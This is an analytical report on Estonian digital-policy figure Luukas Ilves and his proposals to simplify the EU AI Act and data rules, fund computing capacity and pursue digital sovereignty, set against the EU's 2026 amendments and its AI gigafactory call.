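# Luukas Ilves on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and digital sovereignty

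## Who Luukas Ilves is and the European debate he entered

Luukas Kristjan Ilves is an Estonian digital policy specialist and the son of Toomas Hendrik Ilves, Estonia's president from 2006 to 2016. From January 2022 to February 2024, Luukas Ilves was the Estonian government's chief information officer, in charge of its digital services and cyber security. He later advised Ukraine's government on artificial intelligence. In 2025 he joined the debate over whether the European Union's AI rules are too heavy, whether it has enough computing power, and how far it can rely on American companies. He argues that Europe should simplify its AI law, bring in American companies on conditions, and rely on open-source software. He has written little on these questions, mostly short articles giving his personal views, so it matters which statements are his and which are a government's.

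### Career

Ilves grew up mostly in the United States, studied international relations at Stanford and came back to Estonia for military service. In *Luukas Kristjan Ilves, advisor to the deputy Prime Minister of Ukraine* (Pearce, 2025), he says his first job was in policy planning at the defence ministry. A few months in, the colleague responsible for cyber policy went on family leave and Ilves took over the portfolio. He describes himself as a generalist, not a deep technologist.

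He went on to run international relations at Estonia's agency for e-government and cyber security, and worked in Brussels in the cabinet of Neelie Kroes, then a vice-president of the European Commission. He worked closest to EU lawmaking from 2014 to 2018, as counsellor for digital affairs at Estonia's mission to the EU. According to CYBERSEC Forum's *Luukas Ilves*, he led the mission's team for cyber security, telecommunications, data and privacy, among other things. In the second half of 2017, Estonia chaired the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws. He led the Council's legislative work on telecoms, data and cyber security in that period, according to the e-Governance Conference's *Luukas Ilves*. The EU also finished negotiating the GDPR, its data protection law, while he was at the mission. The Commission first proposed the AI Act in 2021, after he had left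 the mission.

In 2018 he moved to the Lisbon Council, a think tank in Brussels. Human Rights Estonia's *Luukas Ilves* lists him as the think tank's deputy director, and the Lisbon Council (2021) confirms it. He then became head of strategy at Guardtime, an Estonian cyber security company, and led its work with governments. The e-Governance Conference's *Luukas Kristjan Ilves* lists digital sovereignty, cloud adoption and trustworthy AI among his subjects there. Guardtime sells technology for verifying that nobody has tampered with data, and verification is also central to his account of sovereignty. So before 2022 he had a commercial interest in the field he writes about, though that doesn't make his account wrong. He also chaired an expert committee on AI and human rights at the Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU.

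Ilves left his post as chief information officer in late February 2024, according to ERR News' *Replacement deputy secretary general for digital development may be scrapped*. He stayed on briefly as a ministry adviser, joined the governing Reform Party and ran for the European Parliament that June. He came fourth on the party's list with 5,157 votes and did not win a seat. UNN's *Estonian government digitalization expert becomes Fedorov's advisor* reported that Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's minister of digital transformation, had taken him on as an adviser on AI and digital reform. He also became a non-resident fellow of the International Centre for Defence and Security (ICDS), a think tank in Tallinn.

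His Ukrainian post had ended by November 2026, when the Russian-language article *Украина входит в топ-5 стран, экспериментирующих с "агентным государством"* described him as a former adviser. Since October 2026 he has led the introduction of AI in the public sector on the council of Eesti.ai, according to Äripäev's *Luukas Ilves hakkab Eesti.ai nõukojas vedama tehisaru rakendamist* (2026). The prime minister and a group of entrepreneurs started Eesti.ai in January 2026 as a national programme for spreading AI through the economy and public services (Government of Estonia, *Government launched the Eesti.ai initiative together with leading entrepreneurs*, 2026). Ilves held no Estonian office when he published his 2025 articles, but anything he publishes now is harder to separate from the state's position.

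### The AI Act

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it applies directly in every member state. It regulates how technology is used more than the technology itself, so the same image-recognition software may be subject to almost no requirements when it sorts parcels but strict ones when the police use it to identify people.

The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring and software that infers employees' emotions. It permits high-risk systems under strict requirements. These systems include AI used in hiring, education, credit, public benefits, policing, migration and the courts, as well as AI safety components in products that EU law already regulates, such as medical devices. Some other systems carry only a duty of openness. Chatbot makers, for example, must let people know they are dealing with a machine. Most remaining software faces no specific requirements. General-purpose models,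 the kind behind ChatGPT, have separate rules, which the European Parliament introduced late in the negotiations.

The heaviest load falls on the provider, meaning the company or public body that develops a high-risk system, or commissions one, and puts it on the market or into use under its own name. Before that point the provider has to:

- set up a process for finding and reducing risks over the system's whole life;
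- check the training data for errors, gaps and bias;
- write technical documentation and instructions, and make the system keep logs;
- design the system so that a person can oversee it and step in;
- test its accuracy, robustness and security;
- complete a conformity assessment, the check that the system meets all these requirements.

After the sale, the provider must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents. In most of the listed fields, the provider carries out the conformity assessment of its own system. Outside bodies are involved mainly for some biometric systems and for products that already needed an outside check. Jater (2024), in *AI Unleashed or Tamed?*, a brief for the ICDS, overstates their role by describing the assessment as an extensive third-party check.

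National authorities enforce most of the Act, and the Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for banned practices €35 million or 7%. The Act came into force on 1 August 2024 with this original timetable:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for general-purpose models |
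| 2 August 2026 | Most other duties, including those for high-risk systems in the listed fields |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems in regulated products |

The European Commission reopened that timetable in November 2025 by proposing to amend the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI (*Tehisintellekti käsitlev digivaldkonna koondpakett*, 2025).

### Estonia's doubts, and what Ilves said

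Ilves was in office for most of the negotiations over the Act. His government was openly sceptical of it, but it was Ott Velsberg, the government's chief data officer, who voiced the scepticism. According to Jater, Velsberg told the Estonian parliament in November 2023 that the Act concentrated on regulating Europe's AI industry, did little to support it, and lacked an impact assessment. He also said that 40% of the government's current AI projects would count as high-risk.

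Velsberg gave the 40% figure a month before the final deal. The final text lets many systems out of the high-risk class if they perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, which covers a good deal of what government offices do. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from advanced technology, shared some of the Estonian doubts when Jater interviewed him. He found the risk classes methodologically weak and expected small companies to carry a disproportionate burden. But he thought it impossible to classify every system from evidence about specific cases, because regulators would then have to wait for harm before assigning the risk. That is a good reply to the Estonian complaint, at least where the harm would be serious. Law was also only one obstacle to Estonia's own projects. The National Audit Office of Estonia's *Overview of the development of AI solutions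 in public sector organisations* (2025) groups the main obstacles under data quality, skills, legal and ethical constraints, and IT infrastructure.

Ilves made no prominent statement on the Act during his two years as chief information officer, and Velsberg's words are evidence of Estonia's official position, not of Ilves's own. As a candidate in 2024, Ilves said of the AI economy that "The U.S. and China are moving ahead, leaving Europe behind", and that Brussels could reverse this, in a campaign statement that did not mention the AI Act, according to ERR News' *Luukas Kristjan Ilves to run for Reform Party at European elections*.

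The closest thing to an early verdict on the AI Act from Ilves is in the e-Governance Academy's *AI in government to drive prosperity and innovation*, Federico Plantera's undated write-up of a podcast Ilves recorded after leaving office. Plantera reports that Ilves praises efforts like the Act for harmonising standards, provided that they don't critically thwart innovation. The wording is Plantera's, and someone with almost any view of the Act could offer praise on that condition.

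### What people mean by digital sovereignty

Nearly everyone in the European debate favours digital sovereignty, partly because the term covers several aims. One is the power to make rules that foreign companies must follow. Jater reads the AI Act this way, as an attempt to unify the EU's market and so set the standard for others.

Another aim is for Europe to own its companies, data centres and chips. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, Csernatoni (2025) argues that Europe must invest more and develop its own digital infrastructure. She also warns that the EU's turn towards deregulation could erode democratic oversight and the EU's credibility as a norm-setter.

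A more modest aim is to keep control of technology, whoever made it, by being able to inspect it, adapt it and change supplier. This has appeal for countries that will never build everything themselves. Ilves and his co-author Anna-Maria Osula call their version autonomy by design. Tauno Otto, an engineering professor in Tallinn, takes a position somewhere between control and ownership. In TalTech's *AI at the gates*, he suggests that a small state can gain autonomy in software by using EU resources to build its own language models and open digital twins (simulated copies of real systems for testing), but he also wants local developers to build them.

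A government can achieve one of these aims without another. For example, a ministry might rent American cloud space but hold the encryption keys itself and rehearse a move to another supplier. It would then have a fair amount of control without owning any of the cloud infrastructure.

France and Germany tried to settle the meaning in a joint paper of 17 June 2026, which the German digital ministry published with BMDS's *Deutschland und Frankreich präsentieren gemeinsame Definition von digitaler Souveränität* (2026). They define digital sovereignty as the capability and capacity to "develop, provide, use, adapt and control digital technologies" in an independent, self-determined and secure manner. The purpose is that the EU, a state, an administration or a private organisation can act independently and keep the final decision over its own affairs. The paper then sets out six dimensions:

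1. the ability to enforce one's own conditions, by law or otherwise;
2. the skills to design, deploy and use technology;
3. economic value creation inside the EU;
4. protection of data;
5. the ability to replace a system or supplier at reasonable cost and within reasonable time;
6. resilient infrastructure.

The definition is broad enough to cover all the rival meanings, and the two governments say that strength in one dimension can make up for weakness in another. Under the criteria for the first dimension, a provider's top holding company should have its headquarters in the EU or, under certain risk-based conditions, in a "trusted international partner state". Such a partner should respect human rights, democracy, the rule of law and basic data protection, but the paper has no list of countries. Whether an American cloud company qualifies therefore depends on a political judgement that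 France and Germany left open. The paper is not legally binding and does not cover defence, and both governments reject isolation in it.

In June 2026 the European Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, was trying to pursue sovereignty and faster progress on AI without weakening the EU's digital rules, according to Axios' *5 takeaways from Europe's tech chief on AI* (2026).

### The AI Continent Action Plan and Ilves's reply

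Ilves entered this debate with a reply to one document. On 9 April 2025 Virkkunen presented the AI Continent Action Plan, the European Commission's *Euroopa tehisintellekti tegevuskava* (2025) in its Estonian version. It has five parts:

- **Infrastructure:** "AI factories" around public supercomputers, up to five much larger AI gigafactories with €20 billion behind them, and at least three times the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years.
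- **Data:** a strategy for making more good data available, with data labs attached to the AI factories.
- **Adoption:** a strategy for getting companies and public bodies in important sectors to use AI.
- **Skills:** an AI Skills Academy and easier routes into Europe for foreign specialists.
- **Simplification:** a service desk to help companies apply the AI Act.

Three weeks later, Ilves responded to the plan part by part in *What if the EU Was Really Serious About AI?*, an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), a Washington think tank. He argues that the plan is too timid compared with what the United States and China are doing. He says Europe should concentrate on open source, research funding and military AI, loosen its own rules, and work with American technology companies instead of scorning them.

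The CEPA article proposes changes to spending and law for infrastructure, data and regulation, including amendments to the AI Act and the GDPR. For adoption, Ilves wants public targets with deadlines, such as AI reading 90% of cancer screenings by 2030 and adaptive systems controlling a quarter of urban traffic lights by 2027. He would also make payment for results the default in public contracts above €5 million. A hospital system, for example, might pay for a 20% cut in waiting times and let the bidder choose the method.

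As evidence that Europe lags, he cites figures showing that 13% of its companies call AI core to their business, compared with 49% in the US and 83% in China. The comparison looks shaky because Eurostat found that about 13% of European firms with at least ten employees used AI at all in 2024, and using AI is a much lower bar than having it at the core of the business.

To build skills, he proposes funding 1,000 professorships for ten years to draw senior researchers back from the US, and shifting 10–20% of the Erasmus exchange programme towards degrees that combine AI with fields like medicine or law. He doesn't say what the professorships would cost or which exchanges should shrink.

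He also faults the plan for omitting military AI, which he considers crucial to Ukraine's defence. He wants research funding modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, and he wants Europe to build AI with partners including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea and Ukraine rather than alone.

### His main texts

The CEPA article is one of a small number of texts, which differ a good deal in how much they bear on regulation or sovereignty:

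- **2020:** an article with Anna-Maria Osula on technological sovereignty, the source of "autonomy by design".
- **Late 2024, judging by the events it mentions:** Ilves, in *AI and (digital) resilience*, deals with AI in cyber attacks and defence. He writes there that "If Europe fails, it will not be for lack of regulation", and blames poor execution. He has cyber security, platform and digital identity laws in mind. On AI governance he asks only for clear guidance on what the rules allow in cyber security.
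- **30 April 2025:** the CEPA article, his fullest statement on EU policy, which he marks as his personal view.
- **May 2025:** a paper comparing Germany's digital administration with that of the Baltic states. Intelligent CIO Europe quotes its case for central platforms that every agency can build on.
- **May 2025:** version 1.0 of *The Agentic State*, a white paper on how governments could use AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little human intervention. An expanded version followed in October.
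- **Undated:** the e-Governance Academy's *Unlocking AI’s potential*, a general article on AI in government that takes no position on the AI Act.

*The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) is much longer than the CEPA article, but it says that version 1.0 does not cover the regulation of AI in depth, nor the implications of AI for sovereignty. Its chapter on compliance covers how authorities could use AI to check companies against existing rules, not what rules AI itself should face. That leaves little on Ilves's views of the AI Act beyond three short proposals in the CEPA article.

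## His proposals to simplify the AI Act and data rules

In fewer than a hundred words of the CEPA article, Ilves proposes three amendments to the AI Act: safe harbours for business-to-business AI, EU-wide validity for a decision by any one regulator, and an outright exemption for mature low-risk uses. His proposal on the GDPR is about as short. He complains that the Commission had hinted at amending both laws and then offered companies only a service desk, which was accurate in April 2025. How much his amendments would change depends on details he doesn't give and on what the law already allowed.

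### Safe harbours and 30-day audits

A safe harbour treats conduct as lawful if it meets stated conditions, but Ilves doesn't state any. He writes only that the Act's risk tiers should become gates. Low-risk uses would pass with minimal obligations, and high-risk uses would face "accelerated (30-day) audits via pre-certified templates". Presumably a regulator would approve a template for, say, software that ranks job applicants, and a developer whose product matched it would get an answer within a month.

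The AI Act already imposed only minimal obligations on low-risk uses. Meyers (2025) accepts this in *Better Regulation and the EU's Artificial Intelligence Act*, although he criticises the Act on several counts. A company with an ordinary low-risk tool had to make sure its staff knew enough about AI to use it properly, but had few other duties.

The business-to-business part would have been new, since the Act draws no general line between selling to companies and selling to consumers. But whether the buyer is a business is a poor guide to risk. Employers buy hiring software and banks buy credit-scoring software, but a bad system harms the applicant, who never chose it. A safe harbour for all business-to-business sales would cover a large share of the high-risk list. Ilves is unlikely to have meant that, since he keeps an audit for high-risk uses, but then it's unclear what the business-to-business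 label adds.

Most providers of high-risk systems check their own work, so they have no outside audit for the proposal to speed up. Annex III of the Act lists eight fields of high-risk use. According to the European Commission's web page *Article 43*, biometrics is the only one where the provider may need an outside body to assess its system. Even there, the provider may check its own system if it has followed official technical standards. A compulsory 30-day audit would therefore add a step for a company that sells hiring software. It would save time mainly in biometrics and for regulated products such as medical devices, where the outside check often takes more than a year.

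Ilves's own target for AI in cancer screening depends on software that reads scans, which is a medical device and needs an outside check. A 30-day limit on that check would help a good deal. But a rushed check could also do the most harm here, because a model that misses tumours in one group of patients would keep missing them across a whole national programme.

Many other companies lacked technical standards to follow. The law presumes that a provider complies if it follows a harmonised standard, which is close to what Ilves wants from a pre-certified template. In May 2023 the Commission asked Europe's standards bodies to write these standards by April 2025, the month of his article. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the bodies missed that deadline and another in August 2025, and have so far published one standard, on quality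 management. Finishing the rest would probably help companies more than a new audit procedure. Even then, Meyers thinks the real burden is the Act's substantive demands. A template would shorten the paperwork but leave those demands unchanged.

### Route planning and factory inspection

Ilves says the Act should exempt uses such as route optimisation for public transport and visual inspection in manufacturing. According to the European Commission's *Article 6*, a system is high-risk under the Act if it is a product covered by Annex I, or a safety component of one, and the product must undergo an outside assessment. A system can also be high-risk if it falls under one of the uses in Annex III. The 2024 text defined a safety component as one that fulfils a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property.

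A program that plans bus routes and timetables to cut waiting times and fuel use is outside the high-risk class, because it isn't part of a regulated product and Annex III doesn't mention public transport planning. The closest entry in Annex III covers safety components in the management and operation of road traffic. A program that closes a flooded underpass to buses could fall under that entry, because a fault could drown someone. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force* (2026), from the European intelligent transport association ERTICO, likewise separates route optimisation from safety-critical controls. The adaptive traffic lights that Ilves wants across Europe's cities are a borderline case. Software inside the bus, such as automatic braking, comes under EU vehicle law, and most of the Act doesn't apply to it directly.

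Less obviously, the route planner could be high-risk under Annex III's employment category, which covers systems that allocate work according to people's behaviour or personal traits, or that monitor and evaluate their performance. If it also scores drivers on punctuality and gives the best shifts to the top scorers, it is high-risk. An exemption for anything its seller calls route optimisation could free such a system from the high-risk rules.

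A camera system that checks finished phone cases for scratches is also outside the class, because it stays in the factory and a missed scratch hurts nobody. A camera that stops a press when a hand comes near protects the worker, so it is a safety component of a machine. Under the 2024 text, it was high-risk if the machine needed an outside assessment. Inspection for dangerous faults is harder to classify. A system that misses a crack in the weld of a pressure vessel could get someone killed, but the camera isn't a component of the vessel. On the better reading, it is probably outside the class, though a cautious manufacturer might not want to rely on that.

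In their ordinary forms, both of Ilves's examples were already free of the high-risk duties. An exemption could still have been useful, because the Commission can add uses to the high-risk list. Meyers warns that a company might design a product on the assumption that it is low-risk, then face unexpected obligations that destroy the business case. An exemption in the Act itself would protect against that. Even Csernatoni, who wants to keep the rules, concedes that Europe's reputation for strictness, deserved or not, deters founders. A short list of plainly exempt uses might help with that too, if it described what a system does and not just the industry it serves.

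### One regulator for the whole EU

Ilves uses "passporting" to mean that a single decision by one national authority would be valid in every member state. He objects that the Act "presently allows any EU AI regulator to investigate any AI solution provider", which he finds remarkable by EU standards.

He is roughly right about the powers. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), the original AI Act, each country's authorities police the systems on their own market, wherever the provider is based. If an Estonian company sells hiring software in Finland and Spain, the authorities in both countries can examine it and demand corrections. But neither country's authority has a general power over companies whose products aren't on its market, and powers also depend on the field. Financial supervisors, for example, normally handle the systems that banks use. EU product safety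 law has long let each country police its own market, and the AI Act uses the same enforcement system. Ilves's comparison fits better with the GDPR, which gives a company that operates in several countries one lead authority.

Some national decisions on AI already apply in other EU countries. If the company refuses to fix its software and Finland restricts it, Finland must notify the Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries have to act on it too. But if Finland finds that the software is fine, Spain can still open its own case. Passporting would make favourable findings apply in other countries as well, which would matter most to small companies that can't afford to argue the same point in several countries.

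People who defend regulation should agree with Ilves on this point. *Regulate or stagnate* (2025), a brief from the European Council on Foreign Relations, calls the conflict between regulation and innovation false and blames the lack of common rules. The brief is about the world market, but its argument applies at least as well inside the EU. Meyers fears that a data protection authority in one country and a product safety authority in another will interpret the same principle very differently.

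Meyers also gives a reason to doubt that passporting would be enough. The GDPR was meant to create one set of rules, but he points out that it still led to different interpretations between member states and sometimes within them. This happened even though the GDPR has lead authorities, a system that also gives companies a reason to settle where enforcement is mildest. Meyers would prefer a more assertive AI Office that issues guidance before national interpretations diverge.

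### Anonymised data

On data, Ilves compares Europe with the United States and China. He says American developers can use data from social media and online shopping with few restrictions. China set up a National Data Bureau in 2023 and has been building markets for data. Ilves wants the GDPR to include safe harbours for "clearly anonymized, high-public-value datasets" and to speed up the use of data on the ground of legitimate interest.

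Truly anonymous data was already outside the GDPR, but it's hard to prove that data is anonymous, because the holder has to consider every means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. A hospital that removes the names from its scans may still worry that somebody could match rare diagnoses with other records. A safe harbour would help if it listed the steps a hospital must take and protected a hospital that took them, even if an attacker later identified a patient. But that would shift some of the risk to the patient, so the choice of steps matters a lot, and Ilves doesn't list any.

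Legitimate interest is one of the GDPR's grounds for using personal data without consent. A company must have a proper purpose, need the data for it, and weigh that purpose against the interests of the people concerned. The company makes this assessment itself and needs no permit, so there is no approval process to speed up. Companies hesitate because they can't be sure a regulator will later agree with them, and a clearer rule could reduce that doubt. Public authorities, which hold much of the data Ilves wants to open up, can't use this ground for their official tasks.

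Csernatoni suspects that critics overstate how much the GDPR holds AI back. She argues that strict rules build trust, which encourages people to share better data, but she offers little evidence that trust has produced better data for AI. She also argues that strict rules push companies towards techniques such as federated learning, in which a model learns from data that never leaves the hospital or company that holds it. Ilves and colleagues describe the same technique as good practice.

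The rest of Ilves's data programme does not require changes to privacy law. He would enforce the existing rules on open public data, publish a map of every significant dataset with its legal status and a contact point, and give grants or tax credits to organisations that release good data under open licences.

### What the EU changed in 2026

The Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on 19 November 2025, less than seven months after the CEPA article. Parliament approved the AI part on 16 June 2026, keeping "the law's main provisions and risk-based approach", according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2026), and the Council approved it on 29 June. The European Union's resulting *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) came into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have started.

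The biggest change is one that Ilves hadn't asked for: delay. Duties for high-risk systems in the Annex III fields now start on 2 December 2027, and those for regulated products on 2 August 2028. His own list fared unevenly:

| Ilves's proposal | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Business-to-business safe harbours | Not adopted |
| Minimal duties for low-risk uses | Softer duty to train staff |
| 30-day audits from templates | No time limit; short documentation form for small and medium-sized firms and those just above that size |
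| Passporting | Not adopted; the AI Office becomes sole supervisor of some systems |
| Exemption for mature low-risk uses | Narrower definition of a safety component |
| GDPR safe harbours | Not part of the AI regulation; data protection changes are in a separate proposal |

The narrower definition of a safety component comes closest to what he wanted. It now excludes AI used solely for performance optimisation, convenience or the non-safety aspects of quality control. The European Commission's guidance gives billing controls and quality-of-service monitoring as examples of excluded functions. The bus timetable and the phone case are now clearly excluded too. The pressure vessel remains a hard case, because a system still counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety.

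For machinery, the EU went further than Ilves had asked. It moved machines to a part of Annex I where most of the AI Act doesn't apply directly, so the Commission must add equivalent requirements to machinery law by August 2028 for AI such as the camera on the press. According to a negotiating paper from the Council of the EU (2026), Parliament had wanted to move every product in the same list, including medical devices.

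Ilves had proposed a national authority for supervision, but the EU chose a central one. The AI Office alone now supervises AI systems that run on a general-purpose model from the same company, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines, with exceptions such as regulated products and critical infrastructure. OpenAI's and Google's own assistants therefore have a single supervisor for most purposes, while an Estonian company that builds hiring software on another company's model does not.

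The new regulation also made the Act stricter in one respect. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems intended to produce child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban also covers systems that foreseeably produce such material and lack reasonable safeguards.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". In her view, Brussels only gained time. That criticism is fair for makers of hiring or credit-scoring software, whose duties are nearly the same as before but start later. It is less fair for machine manufacturers.

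The Commission's separate proposal on data would confirm that developers may rely on legitimate interest to train and run AI, with safeguards. It would also narrow what counts as personal data for a holder who can't identify anyone from it. Both changes would bring the rules closer to what Ilves proposes. Parliament was still working on the proposal in May 2026, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* (2026). One change on data did get into the AI Act, which now lets developers and users of any AI system process sensitive data, such as people's ethnicity, to find and correct harmful bias if no other data will do. Before, only providers of high-risk systems could.

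### Whether the rules slow European AI

Ilves takes it for granted that regulation holds European AI back. Meyers offers some evidence for this, writing that technology companies appear to have slowed or paused the launch of some AI features in Europe, at least partly because of the Act. But he writes that other factors seem to play a much bigger role in the EU's weak growth. Csernatoni blames fragmented markets, dependence on foreign cloud companies and a lack of money. She cites figures showing that the EU attracted $8 billion in venture capital for AI in 2023, compared with $68 billion in the US.

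The AI Act is unlikely to explain much of that funding gap, since it wasn't yet law in 2023 and its high-risk duties still don't apply. The GDPR has applied since 2018 and could have contributed, and investors may also have stayed away because they expected stricter rules. No one in this debate has a clean way to isolate the effect of regulation. Ilves's amendments would probably reduce uncertainty for companies and prevent some duplicate investigations, but they seem unlikely to close a gap of that size.

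If the EU checks fewer AI systems in advance, as Ilves wants, it has more reason to make clear who is liable when one causes harm. In 2025 the Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier for victims to show that an AI system caused their loss. Ilves mentions the withdrawal only as a sign that Brussels was willing to deregulate. Csernatoni objects that it leaves gaps in protection against discrimination and purely financial loss. Meyers also regrets the withdrawal, because the directive could have clarified which company is responsible for what.

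### How he weighs the risks

Ilves explains his view of risk more fully in his essay on AI in government for the e-Governance Academy. He asks governments to consider what they lose by not having AI. An imperfect system, he argues, can still be more consistent, predictable and fair than human decision-makers, and "you can't bribe a computer". But someone can still bribe the people who set the computer up, and a faulty system repeats its error in every case. The comparison with humans is sensible, but the AI Act doesn't require it. A provider has to reduce the risks to an acceptable level, whether or not the official the system replaces did any better.

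He acknowledges the dangers of AI, citing a British algorithm for allocating donor organs that went wrong because its design was too simple and it lacked feedback loops to catch errors. The AI Act's duty to monitor high-risk systems after release addresses that kind of failure. His own main remedy is openness about data, algorithms, software and results, so that outsiders can find mistakes. He also expects governments to need "AI to monitor AI" as models grow more complex, though a monitoring model may miss errors that it would also make. He calls inaction the real risk, but warns that governments that act too quickly without checks and balances may amplify bias or lose the public's trust.

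In *The Agentic State*, Ilves and colleagues apply the idea of AI monitoring to regulation in general. They put the cost of compliance and reporting in the EU at up to 3.5% of GDP, but their source is a 2006 Commission paper, which predates the GDPR and the AI Act. They accept the purpose of the rules but object to how authorities enforce them. A certificate, they write, may show only that a company complied on one day two years ago. They would have an AI agent check the company's live data and tell the regulator only whether the company complies, while the data stayed inside the company. With better monitoring, regulators could cautiously relax requirements that now include a wide safety margin.

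This is hard to reconcile with the 30-day audits that Ilves had proposed a few weeks earlier. A template-based audit gives a snapshot of the kind he and his colleagues criticise, and an AI system may change with its next update. Continuous checks would suit AI better if regulators could trust the agent, but the company has a strong incentive to influence the information the agent receives. The white paper calls for a verifiable, tamper-resistant algorithm but leaves open what audit trails and appeals it would need.

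The chapter on rulemaking goes much further, proposing that legislators set broad goals while AI agents adjust the detailed rules and thresholds with little or no human intervention. A city might tell its agent to bring particulate pollution below harmful levels at the lowest total cost, and the agent would negotiate with companies' agents. As safeguards, Ilves and his colleagues suggest a record of the reasoning behind every decision, a human override for high-risk decisions, a legally responsible person or institution for each agent, and published figures on errors and fairness. Much of this resembles what the AI Act already requires of high-risk systems, such as logs and human oversight.

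Businesses also want predictability from simpler regulation. Meyers argues that investors in AI need stable, predictable rules because they commit large sums long before they see a return. A threshold that an agent can change overnight would be harder to plan around than anything in the AI Act.

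## His proposals on computing capacity, US cloud companies and open-source AI

Ilves thinks Europe would get computing power sooner by paying companies that already sell it than by building AI gigafactories. In his CEPA article, he proposes spending the gigafactory money on long-term contracts with commercial providers. He would also give American hyperscalers full access to the European market if they met certain conditions. The EU has since adopted something close to the first idea. The second has looked weaker since June 2026, when a US government order cut European users off from two American AI models for almost three weeks.

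### Paying for compute in advance

A data-centre company has to buy chips and power equipment before it earns anything. If a government promises to buy a set amount of computing time for, say, eight years, the company can show the contract to a bank and borrow more cheaply. The government pays only once the machines are running. Ilves would also accept "subsidized demand", which presumably means helping start-ups or universities to pay a provider of their choice. He hopes this will triple Europe's data-centre capacity by 2028, instead of by 2030–32 as the Commission planned.

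These two methods would probably benefit different companies. A government that signs a contract can choose a European provider. If users choose, much of the money is likely to go to American firms, because the EU gets 70% of its cloud computing from outside its borders (Nolan, 2026, *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*).

Ilves's complaint about scale is fair. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent about $410 billion on capital investment in 2025 and were on course to spend $725 billion in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). The Commission's €20 billion, or about $23 billion, would have covered three weeks of that spending in 2025 and twelve days in 2026. The companies invest worldwide, and not only in AI, but the gap is so large that this makes little difference. Because Ilves would redirect the €20 billion rather than add to it, his plan works only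 if the guaranteed demand attracts far more private money.

Besides capital, Nolan lists high energy costs and regulation as obstacles, and a purchase contract doesn't help connect a data centre to the grid. Tripling capacity in three years was therefore very ambitious. Long contracts make borrowing cheaper, but AI chips age quickly, so the government may end up paying high prices for old ones. Ilves doesn't discuss this trade-off.

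### The gigafactory call of 2026

On 30 July 2026, the EuroHPC Joint Undertaking, through which the EU and participating countries buy supercomputers, opened a call for up to seven AI gigafactories. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes four medium sites with at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each and three large ones with at least 100,000.

EU law allowed the organisers to help pay for construction or to buy computing time in advance. They chose to buy time, according to Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026). The EU will commit no more than 17% of the cost of a site's computing infrastructure, and the participating states must at least match its share. Private partners finance the site and can count on part of their future revenue.

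This is close to what Ilves proposed, except that the money goes to new, purpose-built sites rather than existing cloud companies. His version might have delivered computing capacity sooner. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) gives early 2027 as the date for choosing the winners, who should start operating within 18 months. Those that take the full 18 months would open in the second half of 2028 at the earliest.

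The public money is also less certain than the announcements suggest. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches call for tenders to create several AI Gigafactories* reports up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments, which should attract at least €20 billion from private investors. But the EU has committed only about €1 billion, and another €4 billion depends on its budget after 2027.

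Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in October that the Commission had moved the deadline for bids from 12 November to 3 December after receiving none. That is weak evidence of a lack of interest, since companies tend to submit bids of this size at the last moment. In November, EuroHPC JU (2026) moved the deadline for one part of the call again, to 4 February 2027, so that member states could finish their budget procedures. The other part closed on 3 December, and no result is known yet. At least one group, made up of Nokia, Telia, Verda, Nscale and Skeleton, has formed to bid for a Nordic-Baltic site, according to Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*.

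The call also allows American hyperscalers to be large early customers. The services they sell from a gigafactory "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty", according to the tender documents that Open Future quotes. Ilves would at least have asked them for local data and local research in return. Open Future objects that the customers who can make such large sites profitable are the companies whose dominance the EU wants to reduce. It also doubts that European demand will be of a kind that needs sites this large. Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation at Oxford, told Nolan that Europe should concentrate on smaller, more efficient models, which can run in smaller data centres. If she is right, Ilves's plan has the advantage that a government can let a contract expire more easily than it can find a use for a half-empty gigafactory.

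### Adoption, skills and defence

Ilves's adoption targets are meant to create users for AI. Besides the goals for cancer screening and traffic lights, he wants half of Europe's farms to have real-time crop analysis by 2030. These targets measure how often people use AI, not whether it helps, so a health service could have AI read 90% of its scans without finding any more tumours.

His proposal to pay contractors for results avoids that problem, but a software company could do good work and still miss its target. A hospital's waiting times, for example, also depend on its staff and beds. Ilves wants such contracts to help new AI companies compete, but start-ups, unlike large consultancies, often can't survive a year without payment. Paying part of the price in advance would help start-ups.

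Ilves gives no source for his figures on how many European, American and Chinese companies say AI is core to their business. The figures may well come from surveys with different questions.

His largest proposal on skills is to move 5–10% of the EU's €140 billion social spending programme into AI retraining. That would be €7–14 billion, equivalent to as much as 70% of the planned gigafactory funding, and he doesn't say who would lose the money. He also wants yearly figures for each country on AI graduates, salaries and migration. These would cost little and could show whether the 1,000 professorships he proposes were bringing researchers back.

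His plan for military AI does not specify whose models and cloud services European armies should use. Nolan quotes Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, as saying the most capable models now matter in drones, drone defence and cyber security. An army that builds on an American model needs to know it will still be able to use it in a crisis.

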